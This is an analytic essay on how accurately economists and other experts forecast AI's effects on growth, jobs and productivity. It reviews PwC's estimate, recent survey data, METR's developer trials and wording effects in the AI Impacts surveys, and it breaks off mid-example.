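One of the best-known business forecasts about AI is a June 2017 estimate by PwC, a large accounting and consulting firm, that AI could add up to $15.7 trillion to the world economy in 2030. PwC calculated the figure rather than taking it from a poll, and *The macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence* (PwC, 2018) explains how.

PwC estimated how AI would affect productivity, using past data and its own research on which jobs machines could automate. Its specialists also scored products on how far AI could make them better, more personal or quicker to use. PwC fed these estimates, along with assumptions about how fast firms would adopt AI, into a model of the world economy. In the model, global output in 2030 was about $114 trillion without the new AI and up to 14% higher with it. About 58% of the gain came from consumers buying more because products had improved,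 the part for which PwC had the least existing research to draw on.

PwC tested three less favourable scenarios. The lowest figure, $11.2 trillion, assumed that AI adoption would not reach the level originally expected for 2030 until 2040. The four results, including the original forecast, range only from 9.8% to about 14% of output, but they use the same model and most of the same assumptions, and none covers a gain as small as 2%.

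PwC warns on its website, in *Economic impact of AI by 2030*, that its result is the potential "size of the economic prize", not a forecast of growth. Recessions or trade wars could hide the effect. PwC also assumes that technology would have kept improving at its historical rate anyway, and finds it hard to separate AI's contribution from that trend.

The Global Treasurer's *PwC sees AI boosting global growth* (2017), published in the same month as PwC's first report, presented PwC's upper estimate of what could happen as a prediction, stating that global output "will be 14% higher in 2030" as a result of AI. PwC's technical report is not consistently cautious either, and states that AI "will" raise output by 26.1% in China.

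In *The AI Expertise Crisis*, the blogger reamby describes how the number then spread through policy documents, corporate strategies and investors' presentations, gaining authority by repetition. The essay names none of these documents, so it doesn't show how much the figure influenced any decision. It criticises the estimate but also leaves out the "up to". If a government paper, a bank's presentation and a news story all copied the number from PwC, they are repeating one estimate rather than independently confirming it.

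reamby's main objection is that PwC treated AI as a tool that spreads and raises productivity, and neglected the slow work of changing laws, purchasing rules and professional responsibility. The failed forecast about corporate audits supports this. But PwC did include a slow-adoption scenario, so the disagreement is partly about how slow adoption could be and how much less AI would then add.

Actual output in 2030 won't show whether PwC's forecast was right, because nobody will know what output would have been without AI. But a 14% gain over 13 years implies about one extra percentage point of growth a year, although PwC expected most of the gain to come late. By comparison, executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expected AI to add about half a point a year to productivity at their firms, and reported about a tenth of a point a year so far.

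PwC has since published a wider range of estimates. Our Today reports that in the newer scenarios, AI would add 15 percentage points to global output by 2035 if people trust the technology and companies use it responsibly, eight points with less trust and cooperation, and one point in the worst case. The best case is close to the original figure but for a date five years later, and the worst case is about a tenth of the earlier study's lowest estimate.

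## Economists' consensus on growth, jobs and AI

Economists had published forecasts of growth and employment for decades before anyone asked them about AI. Researchers can compare those forecasts with thousands of actual results to check whether consensus forecasts predicted large changes before they happened and whether forecasters judged their own uncertainty accurately.

### Recessions and booms

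*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compared growth forecasts with results in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. The forecasts came from Consensus Economics, a firm that averages monthly forecasts from private-sector economists. The paper defined a recession as any calendar year in which a country's output fell, and found 153 of them, about 12% of the country-years studied. The table counts a recession as foreseen if the average forecast was for output to fall.

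| Date of the forecast | Recessions foreseen, out of 153 | False alarms, out of 1,153 other years |
|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 |
| April of the year itself | 84 | 27 |
| October of the year itself | 118 | 33 |

In the April before a recession year, forecasters on average expected growth of about 3%. By October they had lowered their forecasts for 134 of the 153 recessions, but their forecasts were still nearly five percentage points too high on average. A column on the economics site VoxEU reports that consensus forecasts made near the end of the previous year predicted none of the 62 recessions of 2008 and 2009.

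In April of the year before, the International Monetary Fund's own forecasts missed 147 of the 153 recessions, and the private consensus missed 148. Agreement between official and private forecasts is therefore little extra reason to believe them.

These results show that economists had little idea a year ahead which years would bring a recession. That isn't evidence of overconfidence, because someone who knew only that 12% of years bring a recession would be right to expect growth every year, and a forecaster can predict 2% growth while still thinking a recession fairly likely.

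Forecasters also missed booms, which An and colleagues defined as years in which growth was more than one standard deviation above the country's average. Even in December of a boom year, forecasts were about 1.5 percentage points too low. Reluctance to give bad news can't explain that error. An and colleagues suggest that economic models may be poor at producing large swings away from a normal rate of growth. If AI did speed up growth sharply, consensus forecasts would probably be slow to reflect it.

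### Confidence and accuracy

The Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected American economists' forecasts every quarter since 1968, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia now runs it. Morningstar's *Can Economists Help Investors Avoid Recessions?* counts eight correct recession predictions in the survey, most of them late, and two false alarms, in 1988 and 2022.

The survey also asks forecasters to divide 100% among ranges of possible growth or inflation. For example, someone might put 50% on growth between 2.0% and 2.9% and spread the rest over higher and lower ranges. The Irish Times (2024) describes a study of 16,559 forecasts from the survey. On average, the forecasters were 53% confident of being right but were right 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right about two-thirds of the time.

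Forecasters were right 23% of the time but expected to be right more than twice as often. A 23% success rate isn't bad in itself, because the ranges can be narrow and growth is hard to predict. If their errors were normally distributed and centred on the range they favoured, the errors were about two and a half times as spread out as their confidence implied.

Short-term forecasts may be better than this average suggests. Liberty Street Economics, the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared how uncertain forecasters in the same survey said they were with the size of their errors. On average, the two matched for forecasts less than a year ahead, but not for longer ones.

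Practice doesn't seem to eliminate overprecision. *Learning to be overprecise* (2024) examines more than 40,000 forecasts that financial professionals made over 20 years for a German survey. They widened their ranges after a miss and narrowed them after a success, as they should, but not by enough to become calibrated. Economists who forecast AI's effects in 2050 will have to wait a long time for results they can learn from.

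### Forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. They first asked how capable AI would be by 2030, then what would happen to the US economy. The questionnaire took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour.

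*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the paper, calls the 69 participants "leading economists". Most specialized in AI or economic growth, and only two came from a separate list of Nobel laureates and other well-known economists. About 3% of the experts the researchers contacted finished the survey. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues reweighted their answers, which made little difference to the main results.

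Respondents read three scenarios for 2030. With slow progress, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. With moderate progress, it can do almost all five-day software jobs, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. With rapid progress, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can cut years of research to months or days. A capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today, but businesses don't need to have adopted it.

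Economists on average gave a 38.6% chance to slow progress, 47.4% to moderate and 14.0% to rapid. Superforecasters gave rapid progress a 12.6% chance and the public 18.1%. The table below shows the economists' median forecasts, first taking everything into account and then assuming each scenario. Growth rates are yearly averages over five years.

| Forecast | Overall | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
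| GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Growth in output per hour, to 2030 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Growth in output per hour, to 2050 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| Unemployment, 2030 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Unemployment, 2050 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

The economists' overall growth forecast was barely above the 2.4% average of the previous five years, but it was higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with, most of which were around 2%. The economists also expected growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that doesn't come from more labour or capital, to rise slightly, from about 1% a year to 1.2% by 2030 and 1.5% by 2050.

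The unemployment rate changes little in these forecasts partly because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. The participation rate, the share of adults who have or are looking for a job, changes more. It was 62.6% in January 2025, and economists expected it to fall to 61.0% by 2030 and 58.3% by 2050. If AI progress is slow, they expected 59.2% in 2050, compared with 55.0% if it is rapid. That 4.2-point gap is around 11 million of about 270 million adults. Karger and colleagues round this to 10 million jobs lost to AI, but warn that the two scenarios could also differ in other ways.

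AI experts expected larger effects than economists did. Assuming rapid progress, the AI experts' median forecasts for 2050 were 5.3% growth and 8% unemployment, while the economists' were 3.5% and 6%. Neither group's median came near the 30% annual growth that some writers on advanced AI have discussed.

### Disagreement about AI and about its effects

Economists could disagree about future growth because they disagree about how capable AI will become or because they disagree about what capable AI does to an economy. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that the main disagreement was about AI itself. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by splitting the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030 into four parts:

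| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Disagreement about growth within a scenario was therefore about 50 times as large as disagreement about which scenario will happen. The middle half of economists gave rapid progress a chance of between 6.7% and 20%. But economists expected growth to be only about one percentage point higher with rapid progress than without it, so raising the chance from 6.7% to 20% raises the overall forecast by only about 0.13 points. When economists were told to assume rapid progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts ran from 2.9% to 4.5%.

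For the same reason, persuading economists that AI will advance faster would hardly change their growth forecast. If they doubled the chance of rapid progress to 28% and lowered the chances of the other two scenarios in proportion, their average forecast would rise from about 2.5% to 2.6%. Karger and colleagues found a similar pattern in LEAP, whose panellists gave rapid progress a higher chance in February 2026 but made similar economic forecasts.

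The method probably understates disagreement about AI. The rapid-progress scenario has no upper limit, so one economist may have imagined software that just meets the description and another something far more capable. The calculation would count this difference as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think the effect is small, because respondents' written explanations described fairly similar technology. They also acknowledge that the survey may have missed people in the industry with the most extreme views. Cunningham could therefore be right about the gap between those people and economists, even if economists disagree with each other mostly about economics.

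### From Acemoglu to Goldman Sachs

Published estimates of AI's effect on productivity differ by a factor of about twenty. Daron Acemoglu of MIT produced one of the lowest in 2024, and Goldman Sachs produced one of the highest in 2023. Estimates from the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, and the OECD fall between these two.

| Estimate | Extra growth per year | Measure |
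|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points | Total factor productivity |
| Penn Wharton | About 0.15 points until 2035 | Productivity and GDP |
| OECD, 2024 | 0.25 to 0.6 points | Total factor productivity |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.5 to 1.3 points | Total factor productivity |
| OECD, 2025 | 0.4 to 1.3 points | Output per hour in countries with high exposure to AI |
| Goldman Sachs | About 1.5 points | Output per worker |

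Acemoglu's calculation multiplies three numbers. He assumes that AI could affect about 20% of the work in the economy, that using it will be profitable for 23% of that work within ten years, and that it will cut the cost of the work by about 14%:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

The result is a productivity gain of about 0.7% over a decade, or 0.07% a year. Because the three numbers are multiplied together, moderate changes to each can change the result a lot. Doubling all three would make the gain eight times as large, about half a percentage point a year, which is the bottom of Aghion and Bunel's range.

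Goldman Sachs assumed that AI could eventually automate about a quarter of work tasks, that most of the affected workers would put the time they saved to productive use, and that those who lost their jobs would find new ones. Its ten-year forecast period begins only once AI is in wide use. It also used output per worker, which rises when companies buy more equipment, whereas total factor productivity excludes that effect. The gap between 0.07 and 1.5 points therefore partly reflects different measures and different decades.

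Neither estimate includes the possible effect of AI speeding up research across the economy. Aghion and Bunel think the extra growth will probably be temporary unless AI can also produce new ideas. If it can, and can also do most other work, higher output would pay for more AI, which would produce more ideas and still more output. In some models this loop makes growth accelerate without limit. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who reviewed the arguments in 2024, gave about even odds that, if AI could broadly replace human labour, growth by 2100 would far exceed anything in recent history.

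Acemoglu's inputs describe what AI could do around 2023, and it can now do much more. That is a good reason to raise the estimated share of work that AI could affect, but a weaker reason to raise the share that companies will find profitable to do with AI within ten years, because that also depends on prices, regulation and how quickly companies reorganise.

### The US economy in late 2026

So far, the aggregate data look much as economists expected, even though AI has advanced faster than most forecasters predicted.

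| Measure | Economists' overall forecast | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.5% a year, 2025–2029 | 4.3% annual rate in the third quarter of 2026, after 2.2% in the second |
| Growth in output per hour | 2.0% a year to 2030 | 2.1% over the year to the third quarter |
| Unemployment | 5.0% in 2030 | 4.0% in November |
| Participation rate | 61.0% in 2030 | 61.8% in November |

Economists deserve little credit for the agreement on productivity, because output per hour was already growing by 1.9% a year when they answered, and a forecast that growth would stay at that rate would have been about as accurate.

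The third-quarter GDP figure looks like an exception. *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (The Standard, 2026) reports that growth was the fastest in three years and that economists had expected a revision from 3.4% to only 3.5%. But *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) also reports growth of just 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025, so one strong quarter is weak evidence about a five-year average.

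AI did contribute to that growth, but largely through spending. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4%. Spending on a new data centre counts towards GDP even if the centre never makes anyone more productive. Imports reduce the effect. If a company spends $100 on servers containing $70 of foreign chips, only $30 adds to American output. Housing investment also fell as data centres drew money away from it. The productivity estimates of Acemoglu and Goldman Sachs don't cover this kind of construction boom.

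US output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026. Economists had expected 2.8%, according to Mutikani's *US worker productivity surges in third quarter*, which also reports that the figure is volatile from quarter to quarter. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives average growth of 2.2% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) also describes consistent growth since the pandemic. AI can't explain all of the faster growth since 2019, because ChatGPT was released three years into that period.

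Revisions make small effects even harder to see. In June, the government cut its estimate of first-quarter productivity growth from 0.8% to 0.3%, according to Quartz (2026). In March, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its count of hours worked in 2024 and 2025, which helped raise average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. That change is nearly three times the effect Acemoglu expects from AI. Economists can't use these data to distinguish his estimate from zero, or to refute Goldman Sachs's estimate until AI is in wide use.

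Unemployment fell from 4.5% to 4.0% in a year, according to IndustryWeek's *November Jobs Report* (2026), although employers cut 6,000 jobs in November. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November* (2026) reports that the labour force shrank by about a million people over the year, possibly because of retirement and tighter immigration. The participation rate has already fallen by half the amount that economists expected by 2030, in little more than a third of the time, but this is not evidence about AI's effect if retirement and immigration explain the fall.

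Total employment can also stay stable while particular groups lose jobs. Karger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and others, who found that employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Researchers in Denmark found a similar fall among young workers, but it wasn't linked to whether their employers had adopted AI, so the American losses may have another cause.

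### Explanations for the small effect

The economists in the survey most often explained their modest forecasts by slow diffusion, pointing to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity measurably. A rough calculation supports their view. Todd estimated that generative AI assisted 5.7% of US work hours at the end of 2025. If AI made each of those hours 20% more productive, output per hour across the economy would be only 1.1% higher after three years of use. The economists expected the share of assisted hours to reach 10.1% by 2030, which would raise the total gain to about 2% on the same assumption.

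AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than might be expected if AI were spreading slowly, but from a small base. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of $100 billion a year. That is about 0.3% of US GDP, and some of it came from other countries.

Poor measurement could hide part of AI's benefit. If a free chatbot replaces an hour of paid advice, the user may be better off while GDP falls. Companies also spend staff time redesigning their work around AI, which counts as a cost now and may raise output years later. But measurement errors would have to be very large to hide a boom. Hiding one extra percentage point of growth a year would mean leaving about $300 billion of output out of the statistics in the first year, $600 billion in the second and $900 billion in the third.

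The main effect may also be yet to come. Computers had been in use for decades before the boom of the late 1990s, when information technology added perhaps 0.65 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth. The economists' forecasts imply that AI will add about 0.2 points by 2030 and 0.5 by 2050. Many economists now take larger effects on jobs seriously. According to an article quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2026), most still see little evidence of disruption but worry that it could come soon and that policymakers aren't ready.

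Data by industry could help distinguish these explanations. If slow diffusion is the main obstacle, productivity should rise first in the industries that use AI most. If measured productivity there doesn't improve after years of heavy use, either the statistics don't capture the benefit or AI is less useful than its users think. A delayed surge is harder to rule out, because the data before it began would look the same as if no surge were coming.

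## Expert predictions of experimental results

Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth may take decades to check. A few research teams have instead asked experts to predict the result of a single experiment before anyone knows it. The result is known within months, and AI hardly changes in that time, so experts who are wrong have probably misjudged the AI that already exists.

### Software developers with and without AI

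*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial from early 2025 in which METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, tested whether AI tools make experienced programmers faster. METR paid sixteen developers $150 an hour to work on 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, in large open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average.

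The developers first listed their tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task, except for 25 early tasks that METR randomised differently. They completed 136 tasks with AI available and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude models, which were among the best at the time.

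METR also described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts, including details of the projects and of how many developers had used AI tools before. The table shows each group's average forecast.

| | Change in working time with AI | Time for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
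| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 minutes |

The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time. This is moderate evidence that AI slowed these developers down, and very strong evidence against a 38% time saving.

The experts had a small financial incentive to forecast carefully. METR offered most of them up to $50, minus a penalty based on their squared error. Under that rule, an expert who predicted a 38% time saving would have earned about $20, and one who predicted no effect would have earned about $49.

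The developers' forecasts contained useful information. The times they expected correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times. They also had some idea of where AI would help most. AI didn't slow them down on tasks where they predicted it would save at least a third of their time, and it slowed them down more on tasks where they predicted smaller savings. They were wrong about the average effect, and they were still wrong after many hours of using the tools.

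Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew the code very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was often unreliable, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about each project. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. An expert who had read METR's description could have anticipated some of these problems.

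### The follow-up trial

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, some of them smaller and newer than those in the first experiment. By then, many developers had started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can work through a task on their own.

In its February report on the experiment, METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced working time by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both include zero.

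METR considers these estimates unreliable because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before refused to do half of their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

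Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. AI saves 10 minutes on six of them and 60 minutes on the other four, or 30% overall. If the developer holds back those last four tasks, the measured saving is only 10%. Because of this selection effect, METR thinks the true saving is probably larger than its estimates. Working time was also harder to record because some developers did other work while an agent was running.

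The follow-up makes the 2025 forecasts look somewhat better. The developers' forecast of a 24% saving is inside the new interval for the returning developers, so it may have been about a year early. But the developers were wrong about the tools they had in early 2025, whose effect they were forecasting.

People's own reports can't replace this kind of experiment. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent believed AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much AI raised the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two, and concluded that both had overstated their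 gains. METR knows of only one study that compares people's own estimates with an experiment on the same people, its 2025 trial.

### A test of laboratory knowledge

Experts made the opposite error in a study of biological risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports on forecasts by 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Most participants did not expect AI to match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of practical laboratory knowledge until after 2030. Working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by April 2025.

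The forecasters knew plenty about the relevant biology. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's memo on the study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 59% of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work. The forecasters may have known much less about the latest AI models.

They may also have been unsure what score AI had to reach. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, which collected the forecasts, explains that the comparison with virologists came later. Some participants may therefore have judged the AI about right but overestimated the human teams. Either way, they predicted that an event at most months away was more than five years away.

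### Laboratory work by beginners

This study compared scores on a test, so Epoch AI goes too far in saying it shows that experts and superforecasters drastically underestimated how much AI could help people with biology. A later trial measured that help directly, and forecasters overestimated it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports an eight-week trial with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* (Parry, Williams and colleagues), 77 forecasters predicted what share of each group would complete three core tasks. The table gives their median forecasts.

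| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The other 30 forecasters were biosecurity experts, whose medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

If the two groups of beginners were about the same size, roughly five people succeeded without AI and four with it. These numbers are too small to show whether AI helped slightly, hindered slightly or made no difference, but they do count against the forecasts. If the true success rate with AI had been 16%, about 12 people should have succeeded, and the chance of four or fewer doing so would have been under 1%. The overall forecast of 27% was even further off.

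The virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate forecasts. Most of their error came from misjudging the beginners rather than AI, since they expected 30% of beginners to succeed with the internet alone. They may have forgotten how hard their work is for someone new to it. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups of forecasters were small, so the differences between them are uncertain.

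Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the results. They now expected a repeat of the trial to find a success rate with AI of only 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. AI improved quickly in 2026, so they may have overcorrected, but only another trial could show whether they did.

### Job interviews and research ideas

Experts don't always overestimate how useful AI will be in practice. In *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines were interviewed by a human recruiter, were interviewed by an AI voice agent, or could choose between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions.

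Only 15% of the recruitment firm's own recruiters expected the AI to lead to more job offers, and 61% expected its interviews to be of lower quality. But in the experiment, applicants assigned to the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer than those assigned to a human, 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to still be there a month later. The AI covered a median of nine topics per interview, compared with five for human recruiters.

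The recruiters may have doubted a system that could take over part of their work. The job also suited AI well, because interviewers followed a guide with similar questions each time. The recruiters predicted only whether each outcome would be better, worse or the same, so the size of their error can't be compared with that of METR's experts.

AI researchers can struggle to predict results in their own field too. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025), 25 researchers predicted which of two research ideas had performed better in experiments, across 45 difficult pairs. Five researchers judged each pair, and their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, about what chance would give. A language model trained on 6,000 earlier comparisons was right 64.4% of the time, a difference of seven pairs.

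On average, 75% of the individual votes matched the majority, compared with about 69% if the researchers had guessed at random. So they seem to have shared some ideas about what makes a method work, but those ideas didn't help them choose correctly on these pairs.

### Misjudging the present

Experts can be too pessimistic about AI's test scores and too optimistic about its practical value. A test usually contains everything a model needs to answer the question. In a large software project, some of the necessary knowledge isn't written down, and developers have to check the AI's output. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that AI agents could often write the core of a change correctly but left out documentation or important tests. A benchmark that checked only the core would count the task as solved, even though a developer would still have to add the missing parts.

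Experts who assume that scores and usefulness rise together may expect high test scores to be far away if they see AI doing little in their own laboratory, or expect too much practical help if they have just heard about a high score. The second explanation could apply to some forecasters in the laboratory trial, since the institute had tested o3 before it surveyed them, but nobody has checked whether they knew the result or whether it influenced them.

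To forecast AI progress, experts must judge both what AI can do now and how fast it will improve. METR's 2025 trial tested only the first judgement. The forecast about the virology test involved both, but AI reached the required level so soon that misjudging the rate of progress can explain little of the error. Forecasters who knew how close the best models were would probably not have chosen a date in the 2030s. AI researchers made a similar mistake in 2022, when they gave future dates for tasks that AI had already completed.

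A wrong starting point can shift every later date in a long-range forecast. LEAP's organisers reduce this problem by showing panellists recent scores. Beliefs about AI's usefulness are harder to correct, because few organisations have measured it and the developers in METR's study misjudged it even after weeks of experience.

Neither METR's 2025 trial nor the virology forecasts can show how often experts make these mistakes. The 88 experts who made forecasts for METR all answered one question about 16 developers. Those developers were working on code they knew unusually well, using tools that were soon replaced by better ones. The clearest miss in the virology forecasts also concerned a single test. Surprising results probably get more attention than results that experts predicted correctly, which would make experts look worse than they are. A fairer estimate would come from collecting forecasts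 before every trial of this kind and publishing them whatever the result.

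## How question wording, sampling and statistics shape the result

Reported expert opinion about AI depends partly on how survey organisers ask questions and process the answers. The AI Impacts surveys of researchers are useful for measuring the effect of wording because the organisers randomly assign respondents different versions of the same question. Large random groups should hold similar beliefs, so if their answers differ greatly, the wording is the likely cause.

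### Every task or every occupation

In the December 2024 round, researchers gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042. Portfolio reports an even-odds date of 2098 for full automation of labour (FAOL), 56 years later.

The two definitions overlap almost completely. HLMI covers every task and FAOL every occupation, and both require unaided machines to do the work better and more cheaply than people. Both exclude work for which being human is an advantage, such as jury service, and both include an instruction to think about feasibility, not adoption. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and FAOL should come no later than HLMI.

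| Survey | HLMI | FAOL | Wait for FAOL ÷ wait for HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 4.1 |

The gap between the FAOL and HLMI forecasts has narrowed in years, but researchers have kept putting FAOL about four times as far away as HLMI. The gap goes back to the first round. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the 2016 medians for FAOL as 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%, while the HLMI forecast was a 50% chance within 45 years.

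Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they list several possibilities. Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so people answering about FAOL may have allowed for wars or collapses. This can't explain much of the gap. In 2023 the median chance of arrival within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. Disruption alone would cut 30% to 2% only if respondents thought it more than 90% likely.

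The questions asked before FAOL may matter more. Respondents first give dates for four particular occupations, including surgeon, and then name one likely to be among the last to be automated, so they reach FAOL with a hard-to-automate occupation in mind. HLMI also depends on the hardest task, but respondents aren't prompted to think of one. Leaving out the earlier questions for a random half of the FAOL group would test this explanation.

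Respondents may also read the two questions differently. "Tasks" may suggest work at a computer, and "occupations" physical work. But as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI Impacts Survey*, the definition of HLMI covers all tasks, not just intellectual ones, which he calls a very high bar. Others may take FAOL to mean that employers have replaced their workers. The question rules that out, yet Sarma and colleagues' review describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Respondents with only a few minutes to answer could make the same mistake as these specialists.

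Readers mostly hear about the earlier date, the one for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

### A year or a probability

The organisers also test two ways of asking for a date. Half of the respondents get fixed probabilities and estimate how many years it will take for the chance of arrival to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half get fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50, and estimate the chance of arrival by each. The HLMI question uses 40 years instead of 50 because of a mistake in an early round, which the organisers kept for consistency. A respondent with settled beliefs would give answers on the same probability curve either way.

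In 2023, respondents who named years expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 17 years, while the answers of those who gave probabilities put that point 34 years away. The table shows the median raw answers to all four versions.

| Median answer in 2023 | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

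Depending on the version of the question, the typical researcher expected the chance to reach 50% in 2043, in 2063, in 2093 or at some unstated date long after 2073. The effect is just as clear for a single occupation. About half of the people asked how likely it was that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043 answered 50% or less, but only about 15% of those asked what year the chance would reach 50% named a year after 2043.

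One possible reason is that each version suggests a different easy answer. People asked for a number of years can offer a round one that sounds reasonable, such as 20, while people asked about the next ten years may feel that ten years is soon and give a low probability. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they weight them equally. If one version is right, this compromise still gives the wrong date.

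Wording can have far larger effects on very small probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when people first saw example odds of rare events. AI researchers are used to numbers and would probably be swayed less.

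### From three answers to a headline date

The organisers fit a gamma curve to each respondent's three points. In this curve, the probability of arrival around time t is proportional to

t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ)

Here t is the number of years after the survey, k sets the shape of the curve and θ stretches it. If F(t) is the curve's total probability of arrival by time t, and the respondent gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for times t₁, t₂ and t₃, the organisers choose k and θ to make this sum as small as possible:

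(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

The headline date comes from the average of everyone's F(t).

A curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three points. Adamczewski found that when the fit is difficult, the curve tends to match two answers closely and miss the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% one. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. That changes odds of 9 to 1 into about 5,000 to 1, but the error in the fitting formula is only 0.1 before squaring. He informally estimated that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

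He replaced the gamma distribution with curves that pass through all three points, and the combined forecast hardly changed. He developed those curves, and the software that produces them is a paid product, so he had no commercial reason to find that they make little difference.

How the forecasts are averaged has a larger effect. Suppose Ana gives a 50% chance of arrival within 10 years, Ben within 40 and Carla within 200, and each forecast follows a gamma curve with k = 1. Each person's probability of arrival by year t is then 1 − 2^(−t/m), where m is 10 for Ana, 40 for Ben and 200 for Carla.

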